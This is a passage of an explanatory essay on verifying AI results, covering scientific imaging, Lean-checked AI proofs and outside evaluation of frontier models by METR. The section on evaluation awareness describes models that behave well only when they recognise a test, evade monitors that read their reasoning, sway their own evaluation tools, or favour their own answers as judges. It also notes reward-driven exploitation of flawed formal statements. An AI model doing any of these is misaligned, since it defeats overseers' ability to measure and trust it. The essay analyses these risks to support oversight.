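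The telescope's researchers handled this by comparing programs that work in different ways. They used three for the black hole in the galaxy M87 and added a fourth for Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) describe in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* how the programs strongly favoured a ring for both. The bright spots on the ring moved depending on the program and its settings, so the researchers treated them as artefacts.

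Suppose each of three programs has a 90% chance of showing a ring if there is one, and a 20% chance if there isn't. If their errors are independent, three rings favour a real ring by a likelihood ratio of

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^3 \approx 91.$$

If all three programs would go wrong together, the ratio is only 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, the same as for one. Agreement can therefore show that a feature doesn't come from an assumption on which the programs differ, but it can't rule out an error in the data or assumptions they share. Most groups in CASP in 2024 built on AlphaFold, so their agreement about a new protein may likewise reflect correlated errors.

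Tests of black hole imaging are less independent than CASP or MASAI. There are only two real cases, and no ground truth for either. Researchers can partly make up for this by running a program on simulated data from shapes they have chosen, such as a disc or a pair of blobs, to see whether it draws a ring where there is none. Nobody knew in advance what the real pictures would look like, but everyone knew that theory predicted a ring. The judges belonged to the collaboration that built the telescope, and they wanted it to succeed, but some of the data are public, so outsiders can check their work.

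None of those programs used a neural network, but astronomers are developing some that do, partly because they are collecting data faster than they can analyse it. Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque method under certain conditions. Its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers should keep track of the biases it might introduce. They should test it first on a kind of problem that other methods have already solved. When they apply it to other kinds of problem, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

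The asteroid trails in the Hubble telescope's archive are a fairly easy case. A network trained on volunteers' classifications flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists who looked at them confirmed 1,701. The scientists didn't need to know how the network worked, because they could judge each picture themselves.

The demand for varied training data comes partly from a failure in cosmology. A network trained on simulated galaxies could estimate from a single galaxy how much matter its simulated universe contained, to within about 10%. It failed on galaxies from another group's simulations, and a network trained on that group's galaxies failed on the first group's. Testing on held-out galaxies from the same simulations would not have revealed this problem, and nobody can say which simulations, if either, are close enough to the real universe.

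PRIMO, a newer method, shows how agreement can be partly built in. It produced a sharper picture of the M87 black hole after learning from 30,720 simulated snapshots. Its makers chose the mass of the simulated black holes partly from the telescope team's 2019 estimate, which came from the same observations. So a PRIMO ring of about the size expected from the 2019 picture would be weak confirmation. A better sign is that PRIMO could still reconstruct simulated black holes when researchers trained it on random compact patterns instead.

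The difficulty is greater for Sagittarius A\* because none of the telescope team's simulations matched all 11 facts about the source that the team compared them with. A network that learned from those simulations could agree with other methods that rely on them and still be wrong, because probably none of the simulations describes the source correctly. Conclusions about the black hole's physical properties depend on the simulations, though the ring itself does not.

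### What these tests leave uncovered

Each test covers only the version of the model tested. On single proteins in 2024, AlphaFold 3 had the same median score as a server running AlphaFold 2, but on seven targets the older version scored more than ten points lower. An update could also make a model much worse on a few kinds of case without changing its median, so an average can't show that a new version can safely replace the old one.

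CASP can test new versions every two years, but MASAI's main result appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. Many Swedish regions already use AI-supported screening, and a region that installs a newer version is relying on software that the trial didn't test.

Nobody could repeat a trial of this size for every update. An independent body could instead keep the trial's scans, whose outcomes are known, and run each new version on them. Only the cancers that one version caught and the other missed would help to show which is more sensitive. If the new version alone caught 30 cancers and the old version alone caught 10, two equally sensitive versions would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. The body would also have to compare false alarms and withhold the scans from the software's makers, who could otherwise train on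 them. Testing on stored scans can't show how radiologists would respond to the new version's marks, so that would require a smaller trial or close monitoring after the update.

The results of MASAI may not hold in other populations. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, which is reassuring, but all the women were in Sweden. Even if the software works equally well elsewhere, the comparison with standard practice may not carry over. In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so a system that saves work by replacing some double readings with single ones would be much less useful. American hospitals would need to compare AI-supported reading with what their own radiologists do now.

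Some predictions can't be checked directly against an observed answer. In 2024, CASP asked entrants for the first time to predict the range of positions that a flexible link between two parts of a protein takes. No experiment shows these positions directly, so assessors calculated what two kinds of measurement would show if each prediction were right, then compared those results with the real measurements. None of the 35 entries came close to matching both kinds, and the entries that best fitted one kind ranked poorly on the other. With only one kind of measurement, the assessors might have mistaken a poor prediction for a good one.

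Other questions take too long to answer. Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths, and a trial might need ten years or more to show whether AI-supported reading does so. The MASAI researchers used interval cancers because these appear within about two years. Fewer interval cancers would be a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the size of the benefit would depend on how many of those cancers doctors could have cured by finding them earlier. A trial that waited to count deaths could settle this, but by then hospitals would probably have long since replaced the version of the software it tested.

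## Can a result be checked without trusting the model that found it?

Entrants in CASP wait months to learn whether their predictions were right, but some other answers take only seconds to check. Suppose a model outputs "8051 = 83 × 97". Someone searching for these factors by dividing 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, would reach 83 on the 23rd attempt. But anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer, whether it came from a mathematician or a neural network.

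The pair of factors is a **certificate**, an output that people can check without trusting whatever produced it. Even if 999 of a model's thousand proposed factorisations are wrong, people can find every wrong one by multiplying the factors, so the model needs no track record. The range of cases it was tested on doesn't matter either, because people check each new answer instead of generalising from old ones.

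A certificate supports only a particular claim. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8051 proves that 8051 isn't prime, but it doesn't prove that 83 and 97 are prime. Some correct answers come without a certificate. If a model outputs only "8053 is prime", it is right, but to check this the user has to ask for a proof or divide 8053 by each of the 24 primes below 90.

Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* uses an old distinction between the context of discovery (how someone came upon an idea) and the context of justification (the reasons for accepting it). Opacity does no harm if the model only proposes ideas and the justification comes from elsewhere. It becomes a problem when the model's output is also the reason for believing the result. This was partly the case in the A-Lab, where machine learning was used to choose the recipes and then to help assess the products.

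### How a proof assistant checks a theorem

The certificate for a theorem is usually a proof. Proofs can be very long, and a human reader may accept a step that looks obvious but is wrong. A **proof assistant** is a program that checks proofs written in an exact formal language. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians and uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of theorems that Lean has already checked.

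In Lean, every step of a proof has to follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can use the definition of even to write them as 2*m* and 2*n*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers. The distributive law turns 2*m* + 2*n* into 2(*m* + *n*). Since *m* + *n* is also a whole number, the sum is even by definition. A small program called the **kernel** checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel doesn't have to find the proof, so it can be simple enough for experts to inspect, no matter how large and opaque the model that wrote the proof is.

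### Fluids, subspaces and primes

In 2026 AI models found proofs of several famous theorems, and Lean checked them.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result controversial, but much of the argument was about who deserved the credit. OpenAI released a proof in Lean along with an ordinary manuscript, so readers can accept the theorem without trusting the agents.

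In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster proved that blowup can happen in the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Together with Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily and that both proofs have Lean versions. The Navier–Stokes proof starts from an approximate solution computed numerically, then shows rigorously that it can be converted into an exact one.

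Anthropic's result of 2 December concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. An invariant subspace is a part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in finitely many complex dimensions every operator maps at least one line into itself. The open question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that has none.

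Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the Lean proof from its source files and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. The auditors also traced every definition in the theorem to confirm that it concerned Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. They then deleted the condition that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the altered version. Two preprints from 2023 had claimed that every such operator does have an invariant subspace, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Readers no longer have to weigh the reputations of the preprints' authors against Claude's, because only Claude's argument has passed a mechanical check.

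The largest of these proofs is of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis. Alpöge found it with Claude and released it on 20 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge published no ordinary written proof, so at first the Lean code was the only evidence.

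### A random number generator started in 1997

A certificate can also settle a question about history. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the internet's traffic using standard curves that the US government published in 2000. The formula for each curve starts from a 20-byte string called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected that the agency had tried enormous numbers of seeds until one gave a curve that it alone could break. The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, who recalled making the seeds from a joke sentence about himself and a colleague.

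In October 2026 Anthropic's team announced that Claude had found the real origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds. Someone had started a standard random number generator, drand48, from the computer's clock and taken its output 20 bytes at a time until a string gave a valid curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, tested this by writing a new version of the procedure. Starting it from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 produces the seed of P-256, one of these curves, on the 1,842nd try.

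The match could hardly be a coincidence. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even with 10,000 tries for each second, the chance of hitting a given 20-byte string by luck would be about

$$\frac{6.3 \times 10^{7} \times 10^{4}}{2^{160}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-37}.$$

So nobody needs to know how Claude thought of drand48, or to trust Solinas's memory, which was wrong. Three years earlier, Valsorda could offer a bounty for the answer because a correct one would be easy to recognise.

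The match proves where the seeds came from, but it doesn't prove that the curves are safe. Valsorda makes a separate argument for their safety. Someone who wanted a weak curve could still have picked a convenient second, and the procedure produced about twice as many valid seeds as the government published, for reasons nobody has worked out. But even if they could choose any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, they would have only about a billion options, and the best-known proposal for planting a weakness needed about a trillion times as many.

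### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that for all natural numbers with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. This fails because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

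Lean would reject any proof of that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone had typed "*n* ≥ 3 and *n* ≤ 2", no number would meet the condition, so the statement would automatically be true and Lean would accept a very short proof. A model rewarded for accepted proofs during training might learn to exploit such mistakes.

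Sometimes the code is correct but proves less than a reader might assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper offers a proof of Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. The papers without code lacked even this check, and three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error.

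Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions its statement needs take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post describes never having met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Trusting the statement because it has been proved resembles Roxanne's trust in her fuel gauge, but it has better grounds, because a random error in a definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. The proof offers little protection against errors that make the theorem trivial.

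The case for the Riemann hypothesis was much stronger, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts in number theory and Lean had vetted, so its writers could not have tailored it to Claude's proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly the same statement.

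### Who checks the checker?

A kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that could let it accept a false proof. Mathematicians guard against this by checking a proof with several kernels. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities report that Lean's own kernel and several independently written ones all accepted it. They checked an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

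Kernels are less likely than language models to share errors, since they are short programs that different people wrote in different programming languages to carry out an exactly specified task. But they all use Lean's logic, and a flaw in that logic could cause all of them to accept a false theorem. Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot do this as long as set theory is sound. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, so they have to trust very little that they didn't trust before.

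Rubinstein checked the proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as did Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude Code only ran the kernels, which determined whether the proof passed. This matters because Anthropic's AI also found the proof, so a check that relied on its judgment could be circular. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported file, so they would have found out if Claude Code had misreported the kernels' output. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks.

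Not everyone can check a very large proof, because doing so can take a powerful computer. In September Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof ran to 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to examine it, the blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. A mathematician without such a machine has to trust people who have one. That is much easier than trusting an opaque model, because those people can be independent of one another and have nothing to gain from agreeing.

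### Proofs about software

Programs are exact objects, so people can prove theorems about them too. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first, because nobody can prove that a faulty program is safe. Such work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

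These proofs hold only for the stated properties and conditions. For a library used with RISC-V chips, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covers even inputs that no tester would think of, whereas a thousand successful trial runs would still be consistent with an error rate of 0.3%. But it doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads. It also doesn't show that the library works correctly, since a password checker could accept every password without ever having a memory error.

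### A theorem that nobody understands

In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without understanding why the theorem was true, but AI can now produce the first without the second. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a bare answer doesn't really solve a mathematical problem, even if it is formally certified. They also warn that a brilliant idea with an incomplete proof can hold a field back.

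Tao (2026) raised a similar worry days before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that a theorem about blowup would make little difference to weather prediction or other practical work with fluids, because engineers and scientists already know well what their simulations can do. The problem mattered mainly because work on it was expected to produce new ideas. An AI-generated solution might supply the answer without those ideas and spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

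The recent results vary a great deal in how well people understand them. Tao ranks the Euler proof as the best digested, because people can read it, and the Riemann proof as the least. The Navier–Stokes proof without outside force lies between them, because its strategy is clear but the paper still needs to be written properly. People can also help explain what AI produced. Buckmaster described over the telephone the ideas behind an earlier blowup proof, which Tao (2026) found "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". The invariant subspace proof is fewer than 4,000 lines of Lean, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a readable walkthrough within days.

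Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the Riemann hypothesis with help from three AI systems. It reduces the theorem to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which the guide fully proves. The guide alone would not entitle a reader to believe the theorem, but the Lean checks do, and they also entitle the reader to use it in other proofs. Even with those checks, the reader can't yet explain why the theorem is true.

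Even the person who obtains a proof may not understand it. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalise a theorem from financial mathematics, a subject Traytel admits to being "quite clueless" about. Three weeks later Claude had written more than 100,000 lines, and Isabelle, another proof assistant, accepted them. Traytel can confirm that Isabelle accepted the proof, but judging whether the formal theorem captures what matters in the original article takes someone who knows the field.

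Some mathematicians now want AI to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like the goal but think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Their caution is reasonable even if every proof is valid, because later theorems depend on earlier definitions, and a bad definition that thousands of files rely on would be very hard to replace.

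### Where no certificate exists

The elliptic-curve seeds show that certificates can exist outside mathematics and code. Claude's answer was about an event in 1997, and people could still confirm it within minutes. A claim can be checked this way if checking an answer is much easier than finding it and a wrong answer would almost certainly fail the check. Most claims about the world don't meet both conditions.

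When a network reads a scan and outputs "cancer", the diagnosis can't be checked by logic alone, because no chain of logical steps leads from the brightness of the pixels to the state of the patient's tissue. A proof assistant could establish that a program calculates a risk score exactly as its formula specifies, but not that the formula fits real patients. A biopsy would be a good check, but it requires a new observation of the patient, and hospitals use scans partly to avoid giving everyone a biopsy. If doctors had to confirm every output this way, the network would save them little.

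Forecasts eventually get checked, but usually after people have had to act on them. Even then, a single outcome may give little evidence of whether the forecast was right. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, 70% could have been the right probability, but so could 40%. Finding out which was right takes a long series of forecasts, which brings back all the problems of judging a track record.

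Advice is even harder to check, because the person who follows it never sees what would have happened otherwise. Someone who takes a job on a chatbot's recommendation and enjoys it might have enjoyed one they turned down more. Randomised trials can show whether a kind of advice helps people on average, but not whether a particular recommendation was good.

People can still check parts of an answer. A model that recommends a drug could also give the guideline it used and the calculation behind the dose. The doctor can then look up the guideline and redo the arithmetic, and needs to rely on the model's track record only for the claim that the drug suits this patient.

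## Who can vouch for the most capable models?

A doctor who can check a dose but not the choice of drug has to rely on the model's track record. That record is especially hard to compile for **frontier models**, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. CASP can score AlphaFold because everyone agrees what a correct protein structure is. A frontier model's task is whatever its users ask for, and much of what matters happens after it answers. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a school that wants to know whether a chatbot leads teachers and students to give up their own judgement. Exam questions wouldn't show that, so somebody has to observe classrooms over time.

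The models also change faster than outsiders can review them. On 5 November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the models the company had in mid-July. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly in public models and becoming harder to measure.

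Developers hold most of the evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on material the public can't see, including internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey.

Finally, the models help to build and grade the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes the company's tests of that model, reports that staff under time pressure used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. The card warns that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could influence the tools meant to measure it. Models used as judges can also favour their own answers, as GPT-5 did with its code. Outside evaluators rely on models as well. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa noted that Claude had checked the mathematics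 in an analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work, but no second human had.

### A model that recognises the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software used cues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't show how much the cars emitted on the road.

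A test of a language model has the same weakness if the model can tell that it is in one, an ability called **evaluation awareness**. A test result bears on ordinary use only if the model behaves alike in both. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of a certain kind of task, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, testers will measure

$$\text{measured rate} = (1 - r) \times 5\%.$$

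If the model recognises 90% of tests (*r* = 90%), the measured rate of harmful acts is 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. A thousand tests would still almost certainly expose the problem, because the model would fail to recognise about 100 of them and would have only a 0.6% chance of committing no harmful act in those 100. At *r* = 99%, it would fail to recognise only about ten tests and would have a 60% chance of a perfect record. Adding more tests of the same kind would help a little, but making the tests harder to recognise would help far more.

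OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such evasion could make evaluation awareness harder to detect, because testers often discover it by reading the model's reasoning. Earlier in the year, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to a machine-written summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR was concerned that evaluation awareness might weaken the report's alignment assessments.

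A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Testers can compare a model's conduct in scenarios it seems to recognise as tests with its conduct in similar ones it doesn't. If it misbehaves equally often in both, its awareness may be harmless. They can also try to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model behaves worse. Both methods depend on identifying recognition correctly, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

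Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and for the people responsible. But a language model might learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it, because training rewards good behaviour in situations that often resemble tests. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks.

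Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between Volkswagen cars' emissions in tests and on the road by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. Monitoring real use is the equivalent for AI and probably the best remedy, but it has limits. The exhaust instruments gave a reading for every kilometre, whereas nobody knows the right answer to many questions people ask chatbots. For the gravest risks, monitoring may detect the first failure only after it has done the damage.

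### Anthropic's estimate and METR's

One of those risks is that AI might speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the results, so Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than extra computing power or other inputs. Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the threshold.

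METR has checked these self-assessments more than once. Anthropic's February report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed too few of its staff, given them answer options that were too coarse, and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report, but it also had evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests.

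The public version of Anthropic's August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

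The public sentence was misleading, though not false on Anthropic's own estimate, because the threshold was also two and readers would have taken the sentence to mean that the company was safely below it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

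METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

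AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted the qualification about well-specified tasks. METR had much less evidence about open-ended work, where success is harder to grade. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

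### What the redacted report supports

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but not what that material contained.

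A reader of the public version can still examine the benchmark evidence, which comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

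So the public evidence alone supports the claim that Anthropic's progress on such tasks has sped up, since all these estimates are above one, but it doesn't establish a factor of two. It gives even less support to the 80% figure for AI's share, which METR presented as a subjective and very uncertain judgement. For both the factor of two and the 80% figure, the reader has to rely on METR as a patient relies on a specialist.

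METR's judgement deserves considerable weight because it has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and contradicted the impression the company gave in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous. Honest evaluators could have read the same evidence differently, and outsiders can't tell how much their conclusions would have differed.

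Suppose the public evidence alone would make a reader 60% confident that progress had sped up by at least half, and that she would be 90% confident if she knew METR had interpreted the hidden evidence well. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that it did, her confidence should be

$$0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 81\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but they show that redaction should reduce, but not eliminate, the weight of METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That could justify more confidence in METR's estimate, but not a higher estimate, because METR had already taken the hidden evidence into account.

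Anthropic's agreement adds less than it might seem to. Pip White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland office, told a parliamentary committee in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions. The company's staff drew on much of the same data. Anthropic also has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress, since rapid progress may attract investors as well as regulators.

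White refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, asking for a confidential copy within a week. His request is reasonable, because commercial secrecy can justify withholding the evidence from the public without justifying showing it to only one outside group. If a second group read the same material and independently reached a similar estimate, the public could be more confident in the result without seeing the redacted text.

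### Who may look, and who may publish

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version. The company could veto publication or redact any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even unused, such a veto makes the absence of damning reviews poor evidence that nobody wrote one, though it doesn't weaken the arguments in a review that is published.

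In October 2026 Anthropic announced closer access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Under the new terms METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, commented that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

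OpenAI announced a broader but more divided arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four groups may notice problems that one would miss, but a problem outside all their scopes could still go unnoticed. A delay of a few months can also mean that findings come out after the model is no longer the company's best.

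Both arrangements are voluntary, as is testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. In a written answer on 3 December, a minister said that the institute has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both reports can be true, but the institute can't guarantee that it will test the next model, because it needs the developer's agreement.

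A new Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first such requirement in any US state. Once audits begin, developers will be unable to avoid scrutiny by withdrawing an invitation to outside reviewers. Auditors who come once a year can't vouch for each model, but they could check whether a company follows its own procedures.

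Cotra doubts that auditors will have much to check, because she thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that scientists can judge the investigators as well as the companies. She is right that a compliance audit can't supply missing science. But an audit could have caught the miscounted survey answer and compared Anthropic's public and private versions of the August report.

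### Lessons from auditors and bank examiners

Financial auditing shows how pay can undermine independence. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. US law now restricts such side work, but companies still pay their auditors.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system for auditing factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These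 auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pay alone.

METR's need for access is a bigger weakness than pay. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments raised over six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But a group that works with a company's equipment, data and staff arguably depends on it operationally. If the company can withdraw these, the group has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without a threat.

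*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers no, partly for this reason. The essay also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. This is a fair objection to calling METR an auditor in the legal sense, but it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong, and some of them have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Such ties are also hard to avoid because few people understand frontier models.

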